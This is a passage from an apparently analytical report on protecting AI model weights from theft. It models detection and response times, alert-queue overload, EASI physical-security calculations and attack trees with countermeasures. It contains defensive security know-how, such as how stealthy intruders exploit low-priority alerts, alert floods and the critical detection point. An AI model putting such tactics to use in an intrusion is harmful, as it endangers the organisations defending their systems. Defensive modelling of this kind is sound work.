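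Any spread in the ratio would produce some of this increase. We can isolate the effect of the connection between speed and stealth by assuming a stronger defender and changing only whether the fast thieves are also the stealthy ones. Half of the thieves need 3 hours per stage and half need 12. The defender's average time to contain a thief is 12 hours for half of them and 3 hours for the other half.

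| Which thieves are harder to contain | Theft probability |
|---|---|
| The quick ones | 21% |
| Neither group in particular | 13% |
| The slow ones | 6% |

Someone who recorded attack times and containment times separately would see the same figures in all three rows. The order reverses if the defender is weak enough, because a thief who is either quick or quiet will then usually succeed, and being both adds little. In a four-stage theft, the reversal happens when a typical thief's chance of success is about 41%. A developer with good defences therefore has more reason to worry about thieves who are both quick and quiet.

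Speed and stealth don't always go together. In Spey and Rogozinski's simulation, highly skilled intruders assess the risk of detection before each move, and if it is too high, they spend time reducing it instead of advancing. This matches the last row, where slower thieves are harder to detect. Which row is realistic depends on whether skill varies more between thieves than caution does. A developer can't easily learn this from its own incident records, because stealthy thieves are the most likely to be missing from them.

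### Which distributions fit

Modellers often choose exponential times because they give simple formulas. *Stochastic Analysis of Cybersecurity Defense Strategies Under Single Attack Scenario* (Kim, 2026) still uses them for both the moment of the defender's action and the time until the defender's next observation. The main alternatives are heavy-tailed distributions, in which very long times are much more common.

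One candidate is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply a time, for example when an unfamiliar system doubles the length of an investigation and a missing log doubles it again. If containment times are log-normal with a mean of 24 hours and a median of 6, about one in 75 is longer than ten days, compared with one in 22,000 for an exponential distribution with the same mean.

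Against the four-stage thief, this log-normal defender has a theft probability of about 24%, lower than any in the first table. His many short containment times help him, not the heavy tail itself. With the mean fixed at 24 hours, a few very long containments must be balanced by many short ones, and half take less than 6 hours. His average is also very unreliable, with a standard error of 21 hours over 20 incidents.

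In a power law, the probability that a time exceeds t is proportional to t⁻ᵏ for some exponent k. If k is 1, times over 100 hours are only ten times rarer than times over 10 hours. The variance is infinite if k is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if k is 1 or less. *MTTR* (2024), a blog post about service outages, suggests checking whether a few long incidents caused most of a year's disruption. If they did, resolution times probably follow a power law, and the average of the recorded incidents is a poor estimate of the true mean.

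Recorded detection times are clearly more skewed than an exponential distribution. Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, collected 2,123 breach notices that organisations filed in California between 2012 and 2020. Organisations took a mean of 102 days to identify a breach, with a median of 20 days and a standard deviation of 232 days. An exponential distribution with the same mean would have a median of 71 days and a standard deviation of 102 days. At least a quarter of the known times were zero days, while the longest was 3,140. Xu and Nguyen conclude that the mean is an unreliable measure of risk. They could not calculate an identification time for more than a third of the notices, so the true distribution could look different.

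The VERIS database shows a similar pattern. Farhang and Grossklags found exact discovery times for 150 cases of hacking or malware, and the mean was 198 days. Defenders discovered 23% of the cases within 20 days, compared with the 10% that an exponential distribution with the same mean would predict.

This is consistent with the constant-hazard curves that Spey and Rogozinski fitted to a later version of the same database, because they fitted separate curves to the durations recorded in days, weeks, months and years. Together the four curves describe a mixture, as in the fast-and-slow example. The fits imply that defenders detect about 25% of the remaining intrusions per day in the days group and 31% per year in the years group. The latter is about 0.1% per day, the rate that Brown and colleagues assume for every thief. Because Spey and Rogozinski sorted the cases by length before fitting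 the curves, the good fits can't show that four separate kinds of intrusion exist.

A mixture of different constant hazards has a hazard that falls over time. In the fast-and-slow example, the hazard of containment starts at 0.26 per hour and drops to about 0.02 per hour after 12 hours, because by then almost all the fast cases have been contained. A thief who survives the first stage can therefore infer that he is probably in the slow group, whereas with a constant rate he would learn nothing about his chances in the next stage.

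The evidence on response times is less direct. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, studied how long programmers took to fix more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software. Exponential models consistently underestimated the longest times, while log-normal and mixture distributions fitted much better. They also examined several years of security tickets at a large logistics company. In the first period they modelled, resolution times peaked at around seven days, which they attribute to a target of resolving tickets within a week. A deadline can give response times a shape that no simple distribution predicts.

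Kuypers and Maillart (2016), in *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience*, analysed 60,767 incidents at a large American organisation and found a power law with an exponent of about 1.5. The 100 largest incidents took up 25% of all the working hours spent on incidents, compared with about 1% under an exponential distribution. The tail became lighter over the six years of data, partly because the organisation had encrypted its laptops, so stolen ones needed less investigation. Defenders can therefore lighten the tail, at least for some kinds of incident.

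Kuypers and Maillart measured hours of work rather than elapsed time, though, and ten people can do fifty hours of work in an afternoon. Fixing a flaw is also a different task from shutting out an intruder. These studies make a heavy tail plausible for the response time R, but they don't establish which distribution R follows.

### What a queue of alerts does to the tail

A sensor may detect the theft within seconds, but D also includes the time the alert waits for an analyst. *From Hype to ROI* estimates that the median organisation receives about 100 alerts a day and the largest nearly 1,000, although other reports put the number above ten thousand. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large operations centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real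 attack. At that rate, an organisation with 1,000 alerts a day would receive one linked to a real attack every ten days.

*SherAgent* (2026) describes a centre where analysts must still review hundreds of high-priority alerts a day after automatic filtering, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours of work a day. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), a study of how attackers could disrupt alert inspection, assumes that analysts spend 80% of their shift on alerts. On that assumption, the centre would need about twelve analysts a day working eight-hour shifts.

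Managers have a reason to avoid spare capacity, since analysts with nothing to inspect still cost money. According to *Two Can Play That Game*, they customarily let alerts arrive only slightly more slowly than analysts can process them. This makes waiting times very sensitive to small changes. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and exponential handling times, an alert spends an average of

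1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

in the system. If analysts can process 100 alerts an hour and 90 arrive, the average is 6 minutes. If 99 arrive, it is an hour.

The same thin margin makes surges dangerous. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the most serious failures come from sudden bursts of alerts rather than from the usual volume. In the example with 99 arrivals an hour, a burst of 1,000 extra alerts would take 1,000 hours to clear. *Two Can Play That Game* describes emergency measures in which analysts give up their other duties, managers help out, and on-call staff come in. If analysts spend 100% of their time on alerts instead of 80%, capacity rises to 125 an hour and the backlog takes about 38 hours to clear. That is still longer than the 24 hours the thief in the running example needs on average. The thief may also be able to cause the burst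 himself.

The order in which analysts take alerts also affects the tail. Vázquez, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, studied how people work through lists of tasks. If someone always does the highest-priority task first, most tasks get done quickly and a few wait for a very long time. Taking tasks in order of arrival doesn't produce this heavy tail. In their model with no limit on the length of the list, the waiting time has a density proportional to t^(−3/2), so the chance of waiting longer than a given time falls only by a factor of about three when that time is ten times as long. They found this pattern in how long Darwin, Einstein and Freud took to answer letters. Security analysts also rank alerts by severity, though whether their response times follow the same pattern is an open question. If a thief triggers only low-severity alerts, those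 alerts could wait in the queue for days while the team's average response time stays low.

If alerts arrive faster than analysts can process them, some are never processed. *Priority queues with bursty arrivals of incoming tasks* (2008) gives the threshold for a queue with arrival rate λ and capacity μ. If priorities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only tasks with a priority of at least (λ − μ)/λ get done. With 1,000 alerts a day and capacity for 800, analysts never get to the 20% with the lowest priority. An overloaded queue therefore adds to q, the share of intrusions that the defender never detects, because analysts never look at some intrusions that a sensor picked up.

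Ndichu and colleagues call the share of alerts on which no analyst makes a decision the uninvestigated rate. It equals q only if each thief triggers one alert. If the uninvestigated rate is 30% and a thief triggers three alerts, analysts who overlook each one independently will miss all three about 3% of the time. If all three alerts have the same low priority, analysts can miss them all up to 30% of the time. Ndichu and colleagues also report that overloaded analysts write rules to suppress whole classes of alerts, which creates blind spots that a sophisticated attacker can exploit.

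More sensitive sensors can make the queue longer. At the logistics company that Etcibasi and colleagues studied, weekly incidents settled at around 100 after early 2020, then climbed towards 500 in 2025. They attributed the rise to new, highly sensitive detection software on employees' computers. The backlog of open tickets also surged. Such software may raise the first alarm sooner but still lengthen D if that alarm waits behind hundreds of others.

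## Physical security calculations: when detection comes too late

An alert can't stop a theft if an analyst reads it after the thief has finished. Engineers who protect nuclear sites have the same problem with guards who may arrive too late, and since the 1970s they have calculated how late an alarm can come and still be useful. Their classic method is the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), from Sandia, a US national laboratory. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented it as a method analysts could run on a programmable pocket calculator. It deals with alarms that an intruder's steps set off, like the step alarms described earlier, but it also accounts for the time a response takes.

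### The formula

The analyst chooses one path to the target and lists the steps along it. For each step, the calculation requires the probability that a sensor detects the intruder, and the mean and standard deviation of the time the step takes. It also requires the mean and standard deviation of the response time R, and the probability that an alarm reaches the guards.

Let dᵢ be the probability that sensor i detects the intruder and the alarm gets through, and let Tᵢ be the time the intruder still needs at that moment. The guards interrupt him if Tᵢ is greater than R. Any of the sensors may raise the first alarm, and only one of them can be first, so the probabilities add up:

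P(interruption) = sum over i of (1 − d₁) × … × (1 − dᵢ₋₁) × dᵢ × P(Tᵢ > R)

EASI assumes that Tᵢ and R are independent and normally distributed. Their difference is then also normal, which gives

P(Tᵢ > R) = Φ((E[Tᵢ] − E[R]) / √(Var(Tᵢ) + Var(R)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, work through an example in which a saboteur climbs a fence, crosses open ground in view of a camera, breaks through a locked door, walks down a corridor and breaks through a second door to reach a vital component. The camera has a 30% chance of detecting him and the sensor on each door has a 97% chance. An alarm reaches the guards 90% of the time, and they need four minutes on average to respond.

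Despite the two excellent door sensors, the guards have only a 35% chance of interrupting the intruder. He takes three minutes to get through the first door, and its sensor goes off only afterward. He then needs another 3.6 minutes, so the guards usually arrive too late. When the second sensor goes off, they have only six seconds left. The camera accounts for 27 of the 35 percentage points, although it is by far the worst of the three sensors.

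Bennett and Sasser then change one number at a time. A camera with an 80% chance of detection raises the probability of interruption to 75%, and guards who respond in two minutes raise it to 91%. If the guards and camera stay the same but the first door's sensor goes off when the saboteur starts on the door, rather than when he gets through it, the formula also gives 91%.

The 91% depends on EASI's assumption that each alarm has its own 90% chance of reaching the guards, so a second alarm can get through after the first has failed. If a broken radio instead blocked every alarm in one attack out of ten, the figure would be 88%.

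### The critical detection point

The calculation becomes simpler if all the times are fixed. Each alarm then either leaves the guards enough time or doesn't, and the last one that does is the critical detection point. The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one sensor up to that point detects the intruder. Training slides by Snell (2014) of Sandia apply this version to a saboteur on his way from a fence to a pump:

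| Step | Detection probability | Duration | Time left when the sensor goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 0.1 | 6 s | 257 s |
| Run to the building | 0.1 | 4 s | 250 s |
| Blow open the door | 0.6 | 80 s | 205 s |
| Run through the building | 0.1 | 5 s | 165 s |
| Cut through an inner wall | 0.7 | 110 s | 105 s |
| Cross the inner area | 0 | 5 s | 50 s |
| Sabotage the pump | 1 | 50 s | 50 s |

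The guards need 120 seconds. The critical detection point is therefore the run through the building, and the probability of interruption is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.71

The sensor on the inner wall has a 70% chance of detecting the saboteur, but the guards would then have 15 seconds less than they need to respond, so the sensor doesn't increase the chance of stopping the saboteur in time. Detection at the pump is certain, but it also comes too late to help.

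Because guards who arrive in time can still lose the fight, Snell multiplies the 0.71 probability that they arrive in time by the probability that they win. For ten guards against seven intruders, the probability of winning is 0.9, and the product is 0.64. With only four guards, the probability of winning is 0.06. In a weight theft, the response time R already includes stopping the attacker.

When the times are fixed, a small change in one of them can make the probability of interruption jump. If the guards needed 200 seconds, it would be 68%, but at 210 seconds it would be 19%, because the alarm at the door would then come too late. EASI smooths out these jumps by using normal distributions for the times. Sandia's spreadsheet version sets each standard deviation to about 30% of the mean (Gordon and Wyss, 2005, *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*).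 With that much variation, and alarms that always get through, the probability in the pump example is 75% instead of 71%. The guards now arrive in time in about 36% of the cases in which the inner wall's sensor raises the first alarm.

The variation can also hurt the defender. In an exercise from Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a sensor with an 80% chance of detecting the intruder leaves the guards 164 seconds to respond, and they need 146 on average. With fixed times they would have a 78% chance of interrupting the intruder, but EASI gives 54%, because the variation is often enough to use up the 18-second margin. A sensor just before the critical detection point is therefore worth much less than it would be with fixed times, and one just after it is worth more.

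### Detect early, delay late

With fixed times, the path matters only in how likely the sensors are to detect the intruder by the critical detection point and how far along the path that point lies. That point's position depends on how long the later steps take. A barrier in front of the first sensor changes neither, which is why *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* leaves such barriers out of its timeline.

Suppose the owner of the pump can afford one more barrier, which takes 20 seconds to get through. If he puts it in front of the fence, the probability of interruption stays at 71%. If he builds it as a cage around the pump, the guards have 125 seconds instead of 105 after the sensor on the inner wall detects the intruder. That is enough time for them to arrive, so the probability rises to 91%. With the normal distributions the gain is smaller, from 75% to 81%. Guards who respond 20 seconds faster would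 help about as much as the cage.

Sensors follow the opposite rule. If the owner swaps the 0.7 sensor on the inner wall with the 0.1 sensor on the fence, the fixed-time result rises from 71% to 90% without any new equipment. So the designer should put the best detection early on the path and the longest delays late. In a weight theft, the last delay is the time it takes to send out the file, which helps only if the response can begin before the transfer ends.

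Additional security measures eventually add little. In the *Path Analysis* exercise, cutting the response time from 146 seconds to 90 raises the probability of interruption from 54% to 88%, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 99%. Adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence after that leaves it at 99%, because the existing sensors already detect almost every intruder in time.

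In the formula, the probability of interruption rises linearly with the detection probability of any one sensor, if everything else stays the same. Extra delay has a large effect when the guards would arrive at about the time the attacker finishes, but little effect when they would arrive far too late or with plenty of time to spare. In *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach*, Setiawan also found a linear relationship for detection and a non-linear one for delay, using simulations of a hypothetical nuclear site.

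A thief has to do more than a saboteur because he must also leave with what he has taken. Snell and Bingham's *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm* (1989) distinguishes stopping an intruder before he reaches the target, which prevents sabotage, from stopping him before he leaves the site, which is enough to prevent theft and usually costs less. In a second example from Bennett and Sasser, a thief takes nuclear material from a similar building. When the outer door's sensor goes off, he still has about nine minutes of work left, including the way out, and guards who need four minutes to respond interrupt him 91% of the time.

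### The weakest path

EASI evaluates only the path the analyst enters, and an intruder may take a different one. Bennett warned in 1977 that the method is only as useful as the analyst's ability to identify the important paths and find realistic data for them.

An intruder who knows the site will use the quietest method until he reaches the critical detection point, because he can take as long as he likes provided that nobody notices him. After that point, an alarm comes too late to stop him, so he switches to the fastest method. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) describes this as stealth or deceit at first, followed by an open attack at high speed. A thief of model weights could likewise spend weeks quietly gaining privileges and then send out the file as fast as the connection allows.

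Another of Snell's examples shows why an intruder might choose a slower route where he is less likely to be detected. He first has to get past a fence, where he has a 35% chance of being detected, or a gate, where the chance is 50%. He can then go through a door in 60 seconds with a 90% chance of detection, or through a duct in 185 seconds with a 75% chance. After that he needs 80 seconds to reach the target and finish, and the guards need 70 seconds to respond. An alarm at either the door or the duct gives the guards enough time, so only the detection probability matters, and a door that took longer to get through would not improve security. If he climbs the fence, the guards interrupt him 84% of the time when he uses the duct and 94% when he uses the door.

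Larger sites have too many paths to check by hand. Snell and Bingham tested a diagram with about 6.7 million combinations of routes and methods for getting in and out. An older program that tried every combination needed more than 25 hours to find the ten weakest paths for each of ten response times. Their new program took about four minutes because it generated the paths in order of vulnerability and stopped once it had found enough. Such programs use stored estimates of how long each way of defeating a barrier takes and how likely the sensors are to notice it, and they can't find a route that is missing from the diagram.

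### How uncertain the inputs are

A single figure such as 71% doesn't show how little the analyst may know about the inputs. Rivera and colleagues report that many barrier tests have only one to three repetitions. The testers also get faster with practice, whereas a real intruder usually has one chance. Old reports rarely make clear how skilled the testers were.

Analysts often compensate by assuming the worst at every step, with short delays, low detection probabilities and a slow response. An intruder who does everything unusually fast is much rarer than one who does a single thing unusually fast, so these assumptions give the longest attacks the least realistic timelines. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. If the analyst splits blowing a hole in a wall into six tasks and assumes a fast time for each, the total can be much shorter than a fast time for the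 whole job.

Rivera and colleagues instead combined test results with deliberately vague prior assumptions to get a probability distribution for each task's duration. They modeled the durations as log-normal because a normal distribution would allow negative times. Their demonstration used real test data for seven barriers and 28 tasks. Adding up the average times gave 3,227 seconds, and the common practice of halving the averages to represent a highly skilled intruder gave 1,614. Their method gave a median of 3,453 seconds, with 95% of the probability between 2,295 and 14,311.

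The choice of method could decide whether a site passes. Suppose the guards need 2,000 seconds and an alarm always goes off at the start. The guards arrive too late according to the halved averages, but in time in more than 97.5% of attacks according to the distribution. The second result is reassuring only if the testers were about as skilled as the intruder, and the very high upper limit is partly due to the small number of tests for some tasks. In a separate demonstration with four barriers and uncertain detection, the probability of interruption had a median of 87% and a 95% range from 73% to 94%.

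In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design Using a Multi Path Analysis*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath addressed both the choice of path and the uncertainty. They simulated 100,000 attacks on a hypothetical site for each combination of intruder strategy and insider help, drawing the detection probabilities at random and adjusting the critical detection point for each path. On average, the guards interrupted an intruder with no strategy 86% of the time and one who knew the weakest path 83% of the time. The latter figure fell to 73% if an insider also disabled a sensor and a barrier. The standard deviations were between 6 and 9 percentage points.

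Drawing the detection probabilities from a normal, Poisson or uniform distribution made little difference. They varied only the shape of the distribution for detection, so this doesn't show that the shape of the time distributions is unimportant. Spending on sensors was also a poor guide to security in their simulation. With about $28,000 worth of sensors, the chance of interruption was 98% in one case and 60% in another.

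In Setiawan's earlier simulations of the same hypothetical site, intruders who rushed to the target did best, which he attributed to an unbalanced design. He concluded that designing around the critical detection point may not suit every site. In Ozkutuk and Chirayath's version, rushing was one of the worst strategies, so the result seems to depend heavily on the details of the design. Setiawan, Chirayath and Kitcher (2019), in *MAPPS*, recommend looking at the low end of the distribution as well as the mean. An intruder who can choose when and where to attack may be able to pick a case in which the defence does badly.

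### From buildings to computer networks

Gordon and Wyss extended these calculations to sites where computer networks control the sensors and locks. In their model, an intruder can hack a network first, switch off whatever it controls, and then attack the building. They gave the whole network a single probability of keeping hackers out and combined it with the EASI result for the weakened building:

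P(defence succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P(network holds)) × (1 − P(interruption after the hack))

Suppose a network controls the door sensor in the pump example. If a hacker turns that sensor off, the fixed-time chance of interruption falls from 71% to 27%. If the network keeps out 30% of hackers, an intruder who tries hacking first succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 29% if he only climbs the fence. If it keeps out 60%, both approaches succeed 29% of the time. Above 60%, better network security doesn't make the site safer, because the intruder will skip the hack and climb the fence.

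Gordon and Wyss found this kind of switch when they varied the numbers for a site with a fence, a portal and a vault. Hacking was attractive only if the network was weak and controlled something important. If physical detection was poor, the intruder had no reason to hack. They concluded that a site has to balance physical and network security, since strengthening one has little value while the other is weak.

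The study doesn't model how long the network attack takes, however. The hack either works or fails before the physical attack begins, and defenders can't detect and stop it partway through. The probabilities, from 10% to 90%, are arbitrary values chosen to show how the model behaves. We therefore can't tell from the study how well EASI would predict a theft that takes place entirely inside a network. For that, an analyst would need detection probabilities and times for every stage.

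At a physical site, staff can measure many of these inputs by trial. They can walk past a motion sensor fifty times and count the alarms, time people climbing a fence, and time the guards in a drill. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides sample test plans for sensors, fence delay and response time in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, which leaves the assessment of computer security to other publications.

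An AI developer can also time its responders in a drill and check whether its sensors notice known methods of attack, as in the MITRE tests that Outkin and colleagues used. Delay is much harder to measure, as Schwartau complained, because a thief who knows of a flaw may get past a software barrier in a minute, while one who doesn't may never get past it. A trial with hired hackers measures only how long those hackers need with the flaws they know. If they get in, the developer will fix the flaw they used, and their time will no longer apply. The one part of the delay that the developer can calculate is the time it takes to send out the weights.

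## Computed attack trees with detection and countermeasures

EASI evaluates one path at a time, and the analyst fixes the order of the steps. A thief on a network may try several methods at once and continue with whichever works first, so the order is also random. An attack tree can represent all these options, but Schneier's version assigns a single number to each leaf. Later researchers assigned random times instead and used a computer to calculate how the attack unfolds.

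A modeller who adds a defender to such a tree must also decide how detection affects the attack. Detection may end the attack, slow it down or force the attacker to repeat a step. Depending on this choice, a two-stage theft can succeed 44% of the time or every time at the same detection rate.

### Trees driven by Markov processes

Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou (2010), in *Beyond attack trees*, adapted a method that the French electricity company EDF uses to study failures in nuclear plants, substations and data centres. They call the resulting trees Boolean logic driven Markov processes, or BDMPs. A Markov process is a random process whose future depends only on its present state, like the races with constant hazards. Each leaf in a BDMP is a small Markov process. A leaf for a step that takes time is idle until the attacker can start that step, then becomes active and succeeds at a constant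 rate. Links called triggers activate one part of the tree when another part has succeeded, which puts the steps in order. Other leaves represent events that happen immediately or not at all, such as whether a stolen password still works.

Their example is an attack on a server that people reach by telephone line. The attacker first dials numbers automatically until he finds the server's modem, which takes 28 hours on average. He then simultaneously guesses passwords (2.8 hours on average), tries to trick someone into revealing one (55 hours), and looks for a software flaw (2.8 hours), which he must then exploit (another 2.8 hours).

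In this version, nobody defends the server. The attacker has a 55% chance of succeeding within the mission time, which the rates imply is 24 hours, and he needs just under 30 hours on average. He would have the same 55% chance against a defender who always removes him after exactly 24 hours. If the defender instead removed him at a constant rate, after 24 hours on average, his chance would be 43%.

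The calculation also ranks the sequences of steps that lead to success. Password guessing completes 73% of the successful attacks, but making it impossible would only lower the attacker's chance of success from 55% to 49%, because he would still be looking for a flaw and he spends most of his time dialling. Doubling the average dialling time would lower his chance to 33%.

Listing every sequence quickly becomes impractical. *Dynamic graphical models for security and safety joint modeling* (Bouissou, Kriaa and Piètre-Cambacédès, 2015) considers an attacker who needs to complete only one of several steps. With ten such steps, there are 9,864,100 ordered sequences of one or more steps, but only the ten single-step sequences matter, because after the first success the other steps change nothing. A BDMP can leave out the rest without changing the probability of success, provided that a completed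 step stays completed. Even so, the largest BDMP that Bouissou and colleagues had analysed by listing sequences had about 300 leaves.

### Four moments of detection

Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou distinguish four moments at which a defender may detect a step:

- Initial detection happens when the attacker starts the step, for example when he logs in from an unfamiliar machine.
- On-going detection happens while he is working on it, and becomes more likely the longer he takes.
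- Final detection happens when he succeeds, for example when he gives himself an administrator's rights and this sets off an alarm.
- A posteriori detection happens afterwards, for example when an analyst reads the logs the next morning.

Initial and final detection occur at the start and end of an attack step, while the other two types depend on time. A posteriori detection can prevent a theft only if the thief still has other steps to complete.

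In the first version of the method, any detection stopped the attack. To model ongoing detection, the analyst had to insert a different kind of diagram into the tree, which Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou found awkward. Later that year, their paper *Attack and Defense Modeling with BDMP* (2010) built detection and reaction into the method. A leaf can now be idle, active and undetected, or active and detected. After detection, the attacker's success rate may be lower, or the step may become impossible.

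The modeller must also decide which steps of the attack the defender's reaction affects. Bouissou and colleagues consider limiting it to the step in which the attacker was detected, but find this unsatisfactory and prefer a reaction that affects the whole attack. A developer who sees someone using a stolen password, for example, would be unlikely to protect the login page but not the server with the weights. In their model, an attacker who has been detected stays detected, so it leaves out a thief who disappears for a month and returns unnoticed.

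The telephone example shows how much the moment of detection can matter. Suppose the defender can detect only the dialling, and detection stops the attack:

| Detection of the dialling | Attacker's chance of success within 24 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 50% chance when it starts | 27% |
| On-going, after 24 hours on average | 38% |
| 50% chance when it succeeds | 27% |
| Afterwards, 24 hours later on average | 51% |

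Finding traces of the dialling afterwards helps little, because the attacker needs only two more hours on average once he has found the modem.

Initial and final detection give the same result here only because detection ends the attack. If detection instead slows the attacker to a tenth of his speed for the rest of the attack, his chance of success is 29% with initial detection and 40% with final detection, because in the latter case he has already finished the longest step at full speed. Similarly, Bennett and Sasser's door sensor was more useful at the start of the break-in, when the saboteur still had to get through the door.

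These detection figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of such methods, reports that the developers of BDMPs acknowledge that it is difficult to assign relevant values to the leaves. A tree with a defender needs more values, because each leaf can have several detection parameters and a second success rate.

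### Detection followed by mitigation

A BDMP leaf switches to its detected mode at the moment of detection, so the model has no response time. Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga's *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* includes one. Each countermeasure consists of a detection event followed by a mitigation event, whose exponentially distributed times correspond to D and R. Once both events have happened, the countermeasure blocks its attack step.

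Let λ be the rate at which the attacker completes the step, λ₁ the rate of detection and λ₂ the rate of mitigation. To block the step in time, the defender has to win two races in a row, so

P(step succeeds) = 1 − λ₁/(λ₁ + λ) × λ₂/(λ₂ + λ)

If the step takes 6 hours on average, and detection and mitigation average 12 hours each, the defender has a one-in-three chance of detecting the attack before the step is complete and, after detecting it, a one-in-three chance of mitigating it in time. The defender therefore blocks the step one time in nine, and the attacker completes it 89% of the time.

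The thief's chance of success also depends on whether a countermeasure covers one step or the whole theft. In the running example with four stages of 6 hours, the thief has the 46% chance calculated earlier if a single countermeasure with these times can end the whole theft. If each stage has its own countermeasure, which starts with the stage and blocks only that stage, the thief's chance is 0.89⁴, or 62%. The second defender does worse despite having more countermeasures, because he loses everything he learned about the thief in one stage when the next one begins.

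Kumar and colleagues apply their method to a tree for an attack by a malicious insider, taken from earlier work on countermeasure trees. They first calculate the insider's chance of reaching his goal without modelling time. Countermeasures reduce this chance less if mitigation can fail than if it always works. They then add time, giving the attack steps success probabilities of 5%, 10% or 25% and following the attack over 10 hours. The insider needs longer with countermeasures in place, but Kumar and colleagues conclude that he is sure to succeed if he has ample time. It is unclear how much longer he needs, because their text gives the time in hours and their graph gives it in seconds.

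The conclusion doesn't follow if a completed countermeasure blocks the step for good. In the example with the 6-hour step, the attacker fails one time in nine, however long he waits. A step with an exponentially distributed duration is certain to succeed eventually only if nobody blocks it. The whole tree may still behave as described if the insider can retry a blocked step or has a route without countermeasures. Such a route makes his eventual success certain even if it takes 500 hours on average, and countermeasures elsewhere then affect only how long he needs.

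Their way of choosing the rates also favours a patient attacker. They turn a success probability p over a time t into a rate with

λ = −ln(1 − p) / t

If the chance of success per hour is constant, a step with a 25% chance of success in 10 hours has a 44% chance in 20 hours and a 94% chance in 100. This assumption is reasonable for guessing a password, where more time allows more guesses. But the 25% might be the chance that a server has the flaw the attacker needs, in which case more time won't help on the other 75% of servers.

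The model can't yet put attack steps in order, which Kumar and colleagues leave to future work. All the steps start together, so an AND node takes as long as its slowest branch. *Beyond 2014*, a later survey by Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), gives the same rule for minimal attack times. If the four stages of the running example ran in parallel, they would take 12.5 hours on average instead of 24. A thief can't send out weights before reaching them, so a parallel model underestimates the time the defender has.

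### Countermeasures that send the attacker back

A defence may also undo the attacker's progress without shutting him out. *A Stochastic Framework for Quantitative Analysis of Attack-Defense Trees*, by Jhawar, Lounis and Mauw, models such defences. In an attack-defense tree, some nodes belong to the attacker and others to the defender, and either side can counter the other. For instance, if the defender installs an alarm, the tree can include a way for the attacker to disable it.

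Jhawar and colleagues criticise earlier models for assuming that a defence stops an attack at once and completely. Their example is a policy of changing passwords regularly. An attacker who has guessed a password has to guess again if it changes before he moves on, but a later change comes too late. Every countermeasure in their model works this way. If it takes effect before the attacker's next step, he returns to the start of the step he had just completed.

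They apply the model to an attacker who wants to run malicious scripts on a server. He scans the network, which takes one time unit on average, and then gains privileges in one of two ways. He can guess the main administrator's password, or he can find a vulnerability and use a program that exploits it. Finally, he runs the scripts. Jhawar and colleagues add the defences in two steps:

| Defences | Success within 5 time units | Mean time to breach |
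|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1.95 units |
| Changing network addresses and layout | 91% | 2.45 units |
| The same, plus frequent patches and password changes | 86% | 2.82 units |

The increase from 1.95 to 2.45 is easy to check by hand. After the scan, the attacker makes progress at a total rate of 6 per time unit, while the network changes at a rate of 3. In one case out of three, the network therefore changes before the attacker makes progress, and he has to repeat the scan. This adds an average of 0.5 scans per attack, and each scan takes one time unit, so the attack takes 0.5 units longer on average.

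Jhawar and colleagues chose all the rates arbitrarily, so the percentages don't show how well real networks would do. They attribute the defences' small effect to having set the defenders' rates close to the attackers'. A network that changed its addresses ten times as often would send the attacker back much more often.

Even then, the attacker would eventually succeed, because nothing else can end the attack in the model. Without defences, he gets in by guessing the password in half of the attacks and through a vulnerability in the other half. With all the defences in place, the shares are 48% and 52%.

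### Caught or sent back

In a smaller example, a thief first has to gain access to the weights and then send them out, and each stage takes 6 hours on average. The defender takes 12 hours on average to detect him and responds immediately. The stage times and the detection time are exponentially distributed.

Suppose first that detection removes the thief for good, so "caught" is an absorbing state, one he can't leave. In each stage, he has a 2/3 chance of finishing before the defender detects him, so by the product formula his chance of completing the theft is (2/3)² = 4/9, or 44%.

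Now suppose that detection only cancels his access, so that he has to start again. If this happens in the first stage, it makes no difference, because an exponential wait has no memory. Let x be the average time he needs from the start and y the average time he needs from the beginning of the second stage. The second stage ends after 4 hours on average, either because he finishes it or because the defender detects him. The defender detects him first a third of the time, which gives

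x = 6 + y

y = 4 + x/3

The solution is x = 15 hours. The attacker would need 12 hours without a defender, so the defender delays the theft by three hours but never prevents it.

| Time since the start | No defender | Sent back | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 59% | 52% | 36% |
| 24 hours | 91% | 82% | 44% |
| 48 hours | 99.7% | 98% | 44% |
| No time limit | 100% | 100% | 44% |

If he watched twice as closely, detecting the thief after 6 hours on average, the thief's chance of success in the "caught" model would fall to 25%. In the other model, the thief would need 18 hours instead of 15 and would still always succeed.

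Real responses can do either. A developer who changes a stolen password but overlooks the program the thief installed on an employee's computer has sent him back. One who finds and removes every foothold has caught him, at least as far as this attempt is concerned. If r is the probability that a detection ends the attack rather than sending the thief back, the theft probability in the example is

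P(theft) = 4 / (4 + 5r)

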